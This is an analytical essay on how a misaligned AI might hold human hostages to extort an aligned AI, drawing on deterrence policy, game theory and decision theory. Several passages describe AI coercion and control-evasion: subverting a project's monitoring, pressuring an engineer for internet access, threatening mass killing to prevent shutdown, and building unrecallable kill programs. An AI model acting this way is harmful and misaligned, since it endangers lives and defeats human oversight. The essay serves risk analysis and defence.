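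Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether an AI or a government was behind a threat. An AI could issue its threats through an allied government, or through one that wrongly believed it was in control. Retaliation against that government's cities would frighten the government but not necessarily the AI.

### Sabotage threats once an AI has hostages

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect major powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any rival AI project that might give its owner overwhelming power. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They say this standoff may soon exist, and deny that they are calling for attacks on other countries. Sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks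 on things unrelated to AI.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence can mislead because, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress, MAIM works by preemption and does not depend on retaliation. States sabotage a project when it starts to look like an imminent threat, so the plan has to work before any AI can take hostages. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, although one critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could be days to weeks. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, China would probably notice an American breakthrough in time unless capabilities jumped unexpectedly.

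*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the deployment of such AIs the latest point at which anyone could react. A hostage-taking AI could leave even less time, because building a weapon that could kill most people might not require superintelligence and could happen before the red line or soon after it. In Shulman's scenario, the AIs have also subverted the monitoring, so the project's own managers would see nothing wrong, and foreign spies reading their reports would learn little more.

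If states act too late and the AI already has its weapon, they can no longer stop the project by threatening its government with sabotage, because that government no longer controls it. Attacks on the AI itself might still work, but they would have to disable nearly all of its hardware. MIRI doubts that they would, since the hardware can be spread across many places and operators. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games where the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects, the race usually slows. Delay is useful against a rival state, but an AI that lost a tenth of its servers could still carry out its threat.

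The most severe sabotage threats would do even less to deter an AI that did not care about the people under threat. MIRI argues that sabotage would probably only delay AI projects, which would push states to threaten punishment, including attacks on non-AI assets. A government would take such a threat seriously to protect its people, but the AI would do so only if it still depended on their work.

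The states would also find it difficult to stay united. They all fear losing control of AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the prospect would alarm even the allies of the state running the project. But if Shulman is right, the AI could approach the country that had fallen furthest behind and offer it the technology it had hoped to steal. A state that might have joined the attack could end up sheltering the AI.

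MAIM could also affect how likely a misaligned AI is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that threats of sabotage would probably be safer than an international arms race, but that states could still build misaligned systems under them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that years of stable deterrence would lead states to train AIs that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, which could encourage power-seeking. It adds that states would train AIs to favour national interests anyway, so the extra danger from deterrence is unclear.

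MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Chip factories and data centres are easier to monitor than an AI's abilities, and their owners could still shut them down without an AI's permission. An earlier red line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and it is unclear whether states would accept that delay before any AI had threatened anyone.

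## A game-theory model of a hostage threat

A target could ignore a hostage threat if it were sure the holder was bluffing, and in the simplest version of the problem it can be sure. Tobias Baumann, who researches how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, describes such a version in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 from him not to press it.

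If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she does not press the button, both keep $10,000. If he refuses and she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting with the last move. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so she does not press it. Bob can predict this, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she has no reason to threaten him.

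The misaligned AI holding ten million people is in much the same position as Alice. Once the aligned AI has refused, killing the hostages would gain the misaligned AI no computing power and would probably start a war. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) shows more generally that a threat extracts no money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off and the threatener cannot commit to doing so.

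The result assumes that nobody else is watching and that each side knows what the other wants. In a companion article, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann leaves credibility aside and asks when the stakes favour extortion. He expects it to work well only if three conditions hold. Alice must stand to gain more than she could lose, and she could gain $1,000 and lose $500, a ratio of 2. Paying must cost Bob less than the extra amount he would lose if she pressed the button. It would cost him $1,000, and he would lose an extra $9,000, a ratio of about 0.11. The button must also do more damage to Bob than to Alice, and it does 20 times as much. Alice meets all three conditions, but she still gets nothing if Bob is certain that she won't press the button.

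### When the target should pay

A real target would seldom be certain, so it has to compare risks. Two simple rules, one for the target and one for the holder, show which risks matter. Neither is a published result, and both greatly simplify the hostage case.

Let L be the target's loss if the hostages come to harm, p the chance of harm if it refuses, and q the chance of harm if it pays. D is the cost of the demand, and F is the cost of further extortion that paying would invite. Refusing costs the target pL on average, and paying costs qL + D + F. The target should therefore pay only if

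(p − q)L > D + F.

Suppose the aligned AI counts the deaths of the ten million as a loss of 100 points and giving up a tenth of its computing power as a loss of 20. It would then give up as much as half its computing power if that were certain to save them. It thinks the holder would kill them with probability 0.8 if it refused, and it counts the later demands that complying would invite as a loss of 10. If it thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the holder would kill them even after it complied, complying reduces the expected loss of life by 50 points and loses 30 points in computing power and later demands, so it should comply. If it puts that chance at 0.6, complying reduces the expected loss of life by only 20 points, so it should refuse.

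The holder is equally likely to carry out its threat in both cases, which differ only in how far the target trusts it to stop. Most discussion of threats is about whether the threatener means them, so this trust is easy to overlook. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro say in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that scholars of international relations have overlooked it. They argue that coercion needs credible assurances as well as credible threats, and that the credibility of assurances depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. Pauly writes in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states get their way only a third of the time, and that they often fail because the target expects punishment even if it complies.

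A target that distrusts the holder may still pay if the holder asks for less. In the example, a target that puts q at 0.6 would pay any demand below 10 points, and one that puts it at 0.3 would pay any demand below 40. The holder could also threaten more people. If L were 400, the less trusting target would give in to a demand of 30 points, because paying would reduce its expected loss by 40. But adding hostages doesn't help the holder if the target thinks that paying makes no difference to the risk, since p − q is then zero.

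F is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it has to cover later demands from the same holder, demands from anyone else who learns that the target gives in, and the damage the holder does with the computing power it has gained. If F were 25 instead of 10, a target with q at 0.6 would refuse even a trivial demand.

### When the holder should threaten

The holder has to guess how likely the target is to pay. Call that chance s, and let c be the holder's cost of carrying out the threat and u the cost of keeping the hostages, for example guarding them and supplying them with water. If the demand is worth as much to the holder as it costs the target, the holder should make the threat only if

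sD > (1 − s)pc + u.

With a demand of 20 points, p at 0.8, c at 5 and u at 1, the threat is worth making only if the target is more than about 21% likely to give in. The holder gains 20 points if the target gives in and loses about 5 on average if the target refuses, so the threat is still worth making if it fails three times out of four.

The rule leaves out the holder's loss from harming the hostages after payment. Including it, with q at 0.3, would raise the required chance only to about 22%. A more serious omission is punishment for making a threat at all, which would add to u. If other parties reliably imposed a penalty of 10 points on anyone who took hostages, the required chance would rise to about 63%.

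### Selten's kidnapper

Under both rules the target can only pay or refuse, but a kidnapped person's family usually haggles. The economist Reinhard Selten modeled this haggling as a game in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976), and *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) describes the game step by step. A kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if he does, names a ransom. The family offers some or all of it. The kidnapper then either kills the hostage or accepts the offer and releases the hostage, and the police may catch him in either case.

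As in Alice's case, the kidnapper never gains by killing. Selten therefore adds a chance that he kills anyway, for non-strategic reasons. This chance is highest if the family offers nothing, falls linearly as the offer rises, and reaches zero if the family meets the full demand.

Suppose the family counts the hostage's death as a loss of 100, the kidnapper has a 50% chance of killing the hostage if offered nothing, and the police have a 20% chance of catching him. In Selten's solution, the family pays any demand up to about 42 in full. Above that, its offer shrinks as the demand grows, so a demand of 100 brings an offer of 12.5 and about a 44% chance that the hostage dies. If the demand exceeds 125, the family offers nothing. The kidnapper's best demand is about 42, the most the family will pay in full.

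The kidnapper's income therefore depends entirely on the chance that he acts against his own interest. If that chance were zero, the best demand would be zero too. Families know that a human kidnapper may panic or lose his temper. It is unclear whether an AI could inspire the same fear. People might doubt that a calculating machine would kill for no gain, or they might understand it so poorly that almost anything seemed likely.

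In Selten's model, better policing also makes the family willing to pay more, because the family gets its money back if the police catch the kidnapper after it has paid. Raising the chance of capture from 20% to 50% in the example raises the kidnapper's best demand from about 42 to 67, although kidnapping still becomes less profitable because the kidnapper goes to prison more often.

Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper has killed the hostage. If the police are more likely to catch a kidnapper who has killed, releasing the hostage remains his best move. If they are more likely to catch one who has released the hostage, killing may become rational. An AI whose hostages protect it from attack could be in the second situation. The aligned AI may be refraining from bombing the hostage-taker's data centres only because ten million people live around them,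 and letting those people leave would remove that protection.

### Indifference and the promise to spare people

A human kidnapper who kills may feel remorse and fear prison. An AI that does not value human lives would lose only what the hostages were worth to it alive and whatever others took from it in response. If the holder in the example lost nothing in either way, it would need only a 5% chance of being paid to make the threat worthwhile. The target would also have less reason to call its bluff, because the argument that Alice will not press the button depends on her losing $500 if she does. An AI that loses nothing by killing has no reason either to kill or to hold back, so a slight preference for being feared could lead it to kill.

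An AI may gain by killing its hostages, for example because it wants their land or wants to stop spending electricity on ten million people who produce nothing. Its threat is then believable, but the target will expect it to kill the hostages even if paid. Both p and q approach 1, so paying achieves almost nothing.

Shavell and Spier also analyse repeated payments. If both sides know that there will be ten rounds, the threatener will carry out its threat after the tenth payment because no more money is coming. The victim therefore won't make the tenth payment, so the threatener has no reason to wait after the ninth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If the game has no fixed end, the victim can keep the threatener from acting by making regular payments. An AI that would gain five points by killing the hostages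 and receives one point a month would spare them as long as it expected more than five further payments. It would have a reason to kill them as soon as it suspected that the payments were about to stop.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, explain why one large payment is a poor way to buy peace between countries. The payment makes the stronger side even stronger, and no outside authority can stop it from asking again. Regular payments can work if the stronger side expects to gain more from them than from a war. But Schwarz and Sonin find that these may also fail if both sides are risk-averse, because each payment shifts the balance of power and the weaker side dreads complete destruction. An aligned AI responsible for many people besides the hostages would probably share that dread, and handing over a tenth of its computing power each month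 would shift the balance quickly.

The holder's leverage should therefore be greatest if it would lose very little and gain very little by killing the hostages. Indifference to people is not enough to meet this condition, because an indifferent AI can still want their land, and keeping them alive always uses some resources. The holder can avoid this problem by releasing the hostages once it has the ransom, since they are then safe whatever it would prefer. It cannot do that if it holds them hostage with a virus that reaches everyone.

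### Making a threat believable

Holders that would be worse off if they killed their hostages have to persuade the target in some other way. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a 1959 lecture, Daniel Ellsberg starts from a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept resistance or punish it. Since punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, he thinks threats are inherently implausible, and he lists four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational, which is easiest for somebody who really is. An AI might bind itself by giving control of its drones to a program that it could not recall. It might also deposit computing power with another AI, which would keep it if the holder backed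 down.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling observes that a threatener gets what it wants from the threat, not from carrying it out. A threatener that expects to succeed can therefore commit itself to carrying out the threat, since it does not expect to have to. The target can likewise commit itself to refusing, and if it has already done so, the threatener's commitment can only make disaster certain. Both may also commit at about the same time, before either has heard from the other.

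Baumann finds no clear solution even when two AIs can read each other's code. The holder might see that the target never gives in and make no threat, or the target might see that the holder has committed itself to the threat and give in. He also mentions an argument that the side that is worse at predicting has the advantage, since it can commit itself and rely on the other side to notice. A government that could not read an AI's intentions might therefore have an advantage if the AI could read the government's.

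Reputation can replace a binding commitment if the holder expects to make more threats. Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. The holder loses little by carrying out the first few, and doing so gives the target evidence about the rest. With ten million hostages, the holder could kill a few thousand and then wait.

Killing some hostages first would not always help the holder, however. Suppose the aligned AI doubts the threat, with p at 0.2 and q at 0.1, so that it would refuse any demand. The holder then kills a tenth of the hostages, leaving hostages worth 90 points, and the aligned AI now puts p at 0.8 and q at 0.3. It would concede up to 35 points. But if p was 0.8 to begin with, the killings might raise it to 0.95 and, by showing how readily the holder kills, raise q from 0.3 to 0.5. The most the aligned AI would concede then falls from 40 points to about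 30. Killing hostages can make the threat more believable but also weaken the holder's promise to spare the rest if its demand is met. As Pauly told Harvard's Belfer Center, nobody can say "Stop or I'll shoot" without implying that a person who stops will be safe.

A hostage holder that can act only much later may have no way to show that its threat is credible. Baumann imagines an AI that demands an internet connection from Bob, an engineer on the project, and threatens that if he refuses, it will kill him after it has taken over the world. Baumann thinks it is unclear whether the AI could commit to this, because after the takeover it would no longer have a reason to harm Bob. He still suspects that an unprepared engineer would probably give in.

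Schelling's best-known method is to create a risk that both sides share. If two people are in a rowing boat and one threatens to tip it over unless the other rows, the other will not believe the threat. Rocking the boat is more convincing, because it might tip over even though neither wants it to. Shared risk suits threats meant to force an action, since the threatener has to start something and keep it going until the other side complies. Schelling's ideal version is a box that spins a roulette wheel once a day and starts a total war if an unlucky number comes up. Its owner cannot stop it until the other side gives in.

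An AI could build something close to that box in software. Suppose the holder gives the drones to a program that has a 1% chance each day of killing everyone in the region and that stops only when the target hands over the computing power. If the killings would lead to a war in which the holder loses 50 points, its expected loss from running the program is about half a point a day, which it might well accept. The target's expected loss is about one point a day. After 30 days the chance that the hostages are dead is 26%. If the target expected the program to run for more than about five weeks, it would do better to hand over the computing power, losing 20 points and another 10 in later extortion, provided that this did switch the program off. The target would also have to be able to inspect the program, since a holder could falsely claim to have built one.

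Schwarz and Sonin consider an aggressor that would be harmed by its own war, the kind of threatener that gets nothing in Shavell and Spier's model. They show that if it can take visible steps that each carry a small risk of war, it can extract a stream of payments, in some cases everything the victim would pay to avoid war. The same is true if it can divide the harm into small pieces. A blackmailer who can do harm only once, or a fixed number of times, gets nothing. Schwarz and Sonin give this as a reason why nuclear weapons bring less political leverage than a large conventional army. By the same reasoning, drones over a city may be more useful for extortion than a virus that would kill everyone, unless the AI can raise the risk of releasing the virus a little at a time.

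### Counterthreats

The target can make a threat in return. Baumann also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, pressing her button effectively costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. Alice can still gain only $1,000 but could lose five times as much as before, so her ratio of gain to loss falls from 2 to 0.4. The ratio of Bob's loss to hers falls from 20 to 4.4.

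In the hostage example, if a counterthreat makes the holder lose 25 points instead of 5 by carrying out the threat, the chance of payment the holder needs rises from 21% to about 53%. If the counterthreat fails, the target ends up worse off, because Bob loses an extra $1,000. If the counterthreat would start a war that killed other people, the target's L would rise, and so would the most it would pay.

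A counterthreat must also be credible, even though the aligned AI would be retaliating too late to save the hostages. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. Since the aligned AI would want to weaken the holder anyway, the harder part may be convincing the holder that sparing the hostages would prevent an attack.

### Several holders, several targets

A target that faces many possible extorters has more to lose by paying. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a forum post, compares this to a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists because there are many of them. It finds extortion effective in the opposite case, when one extorter faces a large audience of potential victims. In the worked example with q at 0.3, the target should pay if F is below 30. Suppose five other misaligned AIs are watching, and paying would give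 each a 50% chance of extorting 20 points. That alone adds 50 to F, so the target should refuse.

Rival holders may also threaten the same people. Baumann calls this a threat auction, in which each extorter outbids the last with a larger threat, and he tentatively thinks it works badly for the extorters. A simple example supports his view. Suppose two AIs with separate viruses each demand 20 points, and each has a 0.8 chance of attacking if refused and a 0.3 chance if paid. The hostages have a 96% chance of being killed if the target pays neither AI and a 51% chance if it pays both. Paying both therefore gains the target 45 points, but the payments total 40 points and invite at least 10 points' worth of further extortion. Refusing both is slightly better than paying both, and paying only one is much worse than either. Refusal is bad for the extorters but also for the hostages, who will almost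 certainly die unless at least one AI foresees it and never makes its threat.

Several targets can be harder to extort than one, because each hopes that another will pay. Baumann supposes that Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten agree to punish her together, she has much less to gain from any one of them and just as much to lose. If they don't cooperate, she can threaten them one at a time. Threatening all ten at once is harder, because a person who pays may still lose the money if the others refuse. Baumann thinks a target might even benefit from splitting itself into several agents with the same values, though he is not confident about this. An AI that can run many copies of itself could try it, but copies that all care equally about the hostages may behave exactly like one target.

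### Extortion or a sale

The model so far assumes that the hostages would have been safe if nobody had made a demand. If the misaligned AI would have killed them anyway, for example by building factories that made the region uninhabitable, giving it something to spare them is trade. Baumann points out that extortion and trade have the same payoff structure, since both sides do better by agreeing than by ending up at the worst outcome. He distinguishes them by the default option, roughly what each side would have done if it had pursued its own interests. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, whereas extortion threatens to leave the victim worse off than the default unless it gives in. *Extortion and trade negotiations* notes that a threat alone does not make something extortion, because people who bargain over a price are always implicitly threatening to walk away.

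The distinction between extortion and a sale matters most to a target choosing a policy in advance. Suppose the target always refuses and everyone knows it. An extorter then has no reason to take hostages, because s is zero and keeping them would only leave it worse off, so the target loses nothing. But if the AI was going to destroy the region anyway, a target with the same policy loses all 100 points. In the example, a target that always pays loses 20 points in ransom and, with q at 0.3, another 30 in expected deaths, for either kind of demand. Refusing is better than paying by 50 points for extortion and worse by 50 points for a sale. Some decision theories recommend ignoring extortion, but they do not imply that a target should refuse to buy something it wants.

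A sale also has a minimum price. An AI that gave up 5 points' worth of land and water by sparing the region would not accept less than 5. That minimum may be tiny if Greenblatt's estimate of what it takes to keep humans alive is right. The holder could still demand a tenth of the target's computing power, because the target values the hostages far more than the holder values the land. That price would be outrageous, but the sale would still not be extortion by Baumann's definition.

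Since a target would be more willing to buy than to pay extortion, an extorter has a reason to pose as a seller. It could announce an industrial project on the site of a city and offer to move the project for a fee. The target would have to judge whether the AI really wanted the site. The target might learn something from how the AI treated places whose inhabitants nobody would pay to save, although an AI that expected to be watched could destroy one or two of those as well. In the example, a target that cannot tell extortion from a sale does better with a policy of refusing only if it thinks the chance of a genuine sale is below about half and extorters believe the policy.

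The two sides could sometimes agree on the facts and still dispute the baseline. Suppose the AI seized the region partly to gain hostages, and its factories would now kill the inhabitants if nobody paid. The demand is extortion if the baseline is set before the seizure, but a sale if it is set afterwards. Baumann notes that even a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency would technically be extortion if a perfectly selfish person would not have helped, yet most people think such laws are legitimate.

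Threats meant to prevent a shutdown are even harder to classify. An AI that threatens to kill the hostages if a government bombs its servers could claim that it is only promising retaliation, and that the default is for both sides to leave each other alone. The government would probably answer that the servers were stolen and that switching them off is the default.

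## Decision theory: would an AI ignore the threat?

An AI that decides whether to give in only after a threat arrives will sometimes give in, and an opponent that can foresee this has a reason to take hostages. Some writers on AI think a capable AI would avoid this problem by being an agent that refuses. If the opponent can tell that a threat would fail, it gains nothing by making one, so an AI that would refuse may never be threatened.

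The argument comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. In causal decision theory, the most popular version among philosophers, an agent compares what each possible action would cause. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes an alternative in which the agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure, the reasoning that leads to its choice, produced one answer or another. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent and an accurate prediction of it are linked in a similar way, so when the agent imagines choosing differently, it should also imagine that the prediction was different.

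### Mechanical Blackmail

In their example, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1 million, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. Since she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

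A victim who follows causal decision theory pays when the blackmail letter arrives, because he reasons that the program is already running and he would rather lose $1,000 than $1 million. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw that he would pay. A victim who follows functional decision theory reasons that she would have run the program if his decision procedure led him to pay, and left him alone if it led him to refuse. He therefore refuses, and because the blackmailer foresees this too, in practice he never receives the letter.

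| Situation | Loss if the victim pays | Loss if the victim refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The letter has already arrived | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The blackmailer predicts perfectly | $1,000 | $0 |
| She wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time | $1,000 | $900 on average |
| She wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.11% of the time | $1,000 | $1,100 on average |

Causal decision theory uses the first row and functional decision theory the others. The last two rows show that functional decision theory does not rule out paying. Refusing is better only while the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1%, which is the demand divided by the threatened loss. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which the victim should pay, but by their own method that would cost a refuser only $110, so they probably meant 0.11%.)

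The same calculation applies to hostages. Let e be the chance that the holder threatens a target whose policy is to refuse, and suppose it always threatens a target whose policy is to pay. In the notation of the last section, the target's expected loss is e × pL if it refuses and qL + D + F if it pays. In that section's worked example, with q at 0.3, these losses are 80e and 60 points. Refusing is therefore the better policy unless the holder would threaten a target known to refuse more than 75% of the time.

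That leaves much more room for error than Mechanical Blackmail does, because the ransom is large and the hostages might die even if the target paid. The tolerable error shrinks quickly if the holder is trustworthy and asks for little. If the target were sure that paying one point would save everyone and invite no further demands, it should refuse only if the holder would threaten a refuser less than 1.25% of the time.

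### What the argument needs from the holder

The blackmailer predicts well, makes her prediction before she commits herself, and acts on it. The victim's policy must also be settled by the time she predicts. A holder with ten million hostages might not meet all these conditions.

The hostage-holder could predict the aligned AI's choice extremely well if it stole a copy of that AI and tested the copy's response to threats. Otherwise it would have to judge by the aligned AI's reputation and past behaviour. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses a problem with this kind of prediction. A predictor might guess someone's choice only from whether they are Scottish or English. MacAskill argues that functional decision theory would most naturally treat such a guess as a mere correlation and give the same advice as causal decision theory. An aligned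 AI that followed functional decision theory might then refuse a holder that had run a copy of it but give in to one that had judged it by reputation, and it might not know which kind it was facing. MacAskill also finds it implausible that the right choice should flip at some point as the predictor gradually becomes more sophisticated.

The order of events is uncertain too. If the holder seized the region to demand a ransom, the target's reputation for refusing might have prevented the seizure. If the holder wanted the power stations and only later thought of a ransom, refusal could still prevent the threat, though not the occupation. But if the holder had given its drones to a program it could not recall, without first considering what the target would do, the target's policy would come too late to influence it.

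A holder that expects a refusal also needs enough reason not to make the threat. In the worked example, a holder certain of refusal loses about five points by threatening anyway, mostly because it might have to carry out the threat. This loss is modest, and the holder's other reasons to make threats may outweigh it.

An agent that follows functional decision theory does not need to commit itself in advance, because it already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. An agent that follows causal decision theory can reach the same result if it prepares. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such an agent would pay for a chance to commit itself to refusing before any blackmail began. If the aligned AI's developers had planned for hostage-taking, it might refuse under either theory. But if it followed causal decision theory and first considered the problem when the hostage-taker's message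 arrived, it would probably give in.

### Committing first

The AI holding the hostages can also commit itself in advance. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, describes agents that care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. Because they ignore how a situation came about, they also give in to credible threats, unless they care enough about their reputation. Two such agents would each want to commit first, as in the game of Chicken, where the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins.

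An agent commits "first" here if the other learns of its commitment while still free to choose, whichever commitment was made earlier. If both commit without knowing of the other's commitment, neither can take the other's into account. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying heavily, but use slightly different formulas for a fair split to decide what counts as bullying. Years later they meet and are locked into a war. In the hostage case, the aligned AI might have committed never to give in, and the holder to kill whenever a target refuses. Ten million people would then die because both sides followed policies they had hoped never to use. Unless the target could retaliate, the holder would lose much less than the target from such a clash, so it has less reason to be careful.

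One objection is that people rarely get into such fights. Kokotajlo replies that AIs could make devastating commitments simply by altering their own code, and that some AIs might be harder to retaliate against than people. He also worries that each AI gains by committing early, when it knows less, even though AIs would do better collectively if they learned more first. Becoming more intelligent later would not necessarily undo a bad commitment. He says he holds these claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

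A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that a superintelligence could avoid being swayed by another's commitments by making its own before simulating the other. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. In any case, not simulating the holder would only protect the aligned AI from being persuaded to give in, and the holder could still commit in the same way.

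Functional decision theory does not settle who should back down, because the holder can follow it too. If the target responds to what it predicts the holder will do, the holder has a reason to be the kind of agent that carries out its threats. This difficulty does not arise in Mechanical Blackmail, because the blackmailer's behaviour is fixed in advance and only the victim chooses a policy. In the comments on MacAskill's critique, the decision theorist Abram Demski defends a related view, updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned its situation. He says this gives a clear standard for a single agent but does not deal with games between several players.

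There may be an updateless argument against taking hostages. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that an agent might reason as if it didn't know whether it would make threats or receive them. If it also thought that other agents reasoned much as it did, its own decision to extort would make it more likely that others would extort it, so it might do best never to extort. But this argument requires a strong correlation between very different minds, and the AI holding the hostages would have to set aside its knowledge that it is the one with the drones. The AI must also have something to fear from threats, and a paperclip AI that keeps its goals secret may have little to fear.

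### A holder that threatens anyway

A holder that expects a refusal may still make the threat. It may have learned to make threats during training, where they usually worked, and keep making them where they don't. It may also misjudge the target. Early AIs could be especially bad at negotiating. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that bargaining skill does not necessarily come with the other abilities that make an AI intelligent. A holder that faces several targets might also kill one target's hostages to frighten the others. Baumann mentions that mafia members can gain respect by carrying out threats, but he expects that such signals would hurt the threatener in most cases.

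Suppose that 20% of possible holders are stubborn, meaning that they make the threat whatever they predict, while the rest predict perfectly and don't threaten an AI that would refuse. In the worked example, a policy of refusing loses 16 points on average and a policy of giving in loses 60, so the aligned AI should adopt the policy of refusing. But if a threat then arrives, the aligned AI can infer that the holder is stubborn, and refusing now loses 80 points while giving in loses 60. An updateless agent still refuses, because it chose its policy for the average result across all possible holders.

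If the aligned AI could recognise stubborn holders, it could give in only to them, which would reduce the average loss to 12 points. Other holders would then have a reason to seem stubborn, or to make themselves stubborn by altering their own code, which brings back the commitment race. To avoid this, the aligned AI would have to refuse holders that had made themselves stubborn for gain and give in to those that training had made stubborn. It is hard to see how it could tell the two apart when it can see only a message and some drones.

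### Refusing when the hostages will die

Critics of functional decision theory think refusing in such a case is a mistake, even if the policy of refusing looked good beforehand. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people, though not infallible, and the victim knows he will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse rarely receive such demands, because the victim has already received one.

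In MacAskill's starker example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box, and she left a note saying so. Had she expected it to take the left box, she would have left that box empty. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box, because an agent that takes it will almost always find it empty and save $100. He thinks any plausible theory should tell an agent to choose the best option when it knows exactly what each one will bring.

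In a hostage crisis, neither option has a certain result, but the complaint still applies. The aligned AI would accept an 80% chance that ten million people die when it could reduce the chance to 30% by meeting the demand. MacAskill's agent burns only itself, whereas the people in the region would suffer most of the harm from the aligned AI's policy, probably without being asked about it.

Demski replies that MacAskill's problem includes a predictor who is nearly always right, so it only makes sense if other outcomes were possible, and an agent's choice should be judged across all of them. Schwarz partly agrees, since an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole lifetime might prefer one that blackmailers avoid. But he points out that the best design depends on the environment, because somebody might punish agents specifically for following functional decision theory. Yudkowsky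 and Soares say that any decision theory could be punished in this way, and claim only that theirs does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves. They admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely, and MacAskill thinks this makes the claim weak.

Both critics offer other ways to build a refuser. MacAskill would judge dispositions and acts separately, so refusing could be a good disposition to have even if the act of refusing was wrong. Schwarz would change what the agent wants. A victim with enough pride would rather ruin the blackmailer along with himself than pay, so refusing becomes rational for him under causal decision theory. In the worked example, paying is 20 points better than refusing once the threat has arrived, so an AI would refuse if it disliked paying extorters by more than 20 points. (Surrogate goals, one of the proposed defences, also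 work by changing what an AI cares about.)

For the designers of an aligned AI, these positions differ less than the argument suggests. All of them accept that building an AI that refuses can be wise, if enough holders would respond. They differ in how stable the refusal is likely to be. An AI that thinks of refusing as an irrational act produced by a useful disposition may talk itself out of refusing while the drones are in the air. Schwarz's proud AI would have no such doubts, but would also refuse stubborn holders that its principals would rather pay.

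### Bargaining so that threats gain nothing

If the two AIs expected to negotiate, they could avoid some of these problems by agreeing to divide resources using a formula that gave no weight to threats. Some formulas do give weight to them. In the one John Nash proposed in 1953, each side first chooses a threat that it must carry out if the talks fail, and the two sides then share the gains from avoiding that outcome.

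In a simplified hostage crisis, the holder can either leave the region alone or kill everyone in it, and the target can do nothing except pay. If the holder leaves the region alone, neither side gains or loses anything. If it kills the hostages, it loses 5 points and the target loses 100. A deal therefore saves the two sides 105 points in total, and Nash's solution gives each side half of that, or 52.5. Since the holder would have lost 5 without a deal, the target has to pay it 47.5 to leave it 52.5 better off. If the holder threatened twice as many people, so that the target stood to lose 200, the payment would rise to 97.5.

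The holder does well because it chooses a threat that hurts the target much more than itself. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a forum post, attributes this to each side in such solutions trying to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Diffractor, who wrote the post, later proposed an alternative in 2022 called the ROSE value. In the simple case where only one side can act, the calculation starts from what that side would do if it cared only about its own payoff. The other side then pays it just enough to choose whatever is best for both sides together.

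If the holder could not get a payment, it would spare the hostages, because it would lose 5 points by killing them. Sparing them is also best for the two sides together, so the ROSE value sets the payment at zero, however many people the holder threatens. Suppose instead that the holder wants the land and would gain 5 points by clearing it. Under the ROSE value, the target then pays 5 points or very slightly more, which is about the least the holder would accept, and the holder leaves the region alone. Under Nash's solution, the target would pay 52.5 points.

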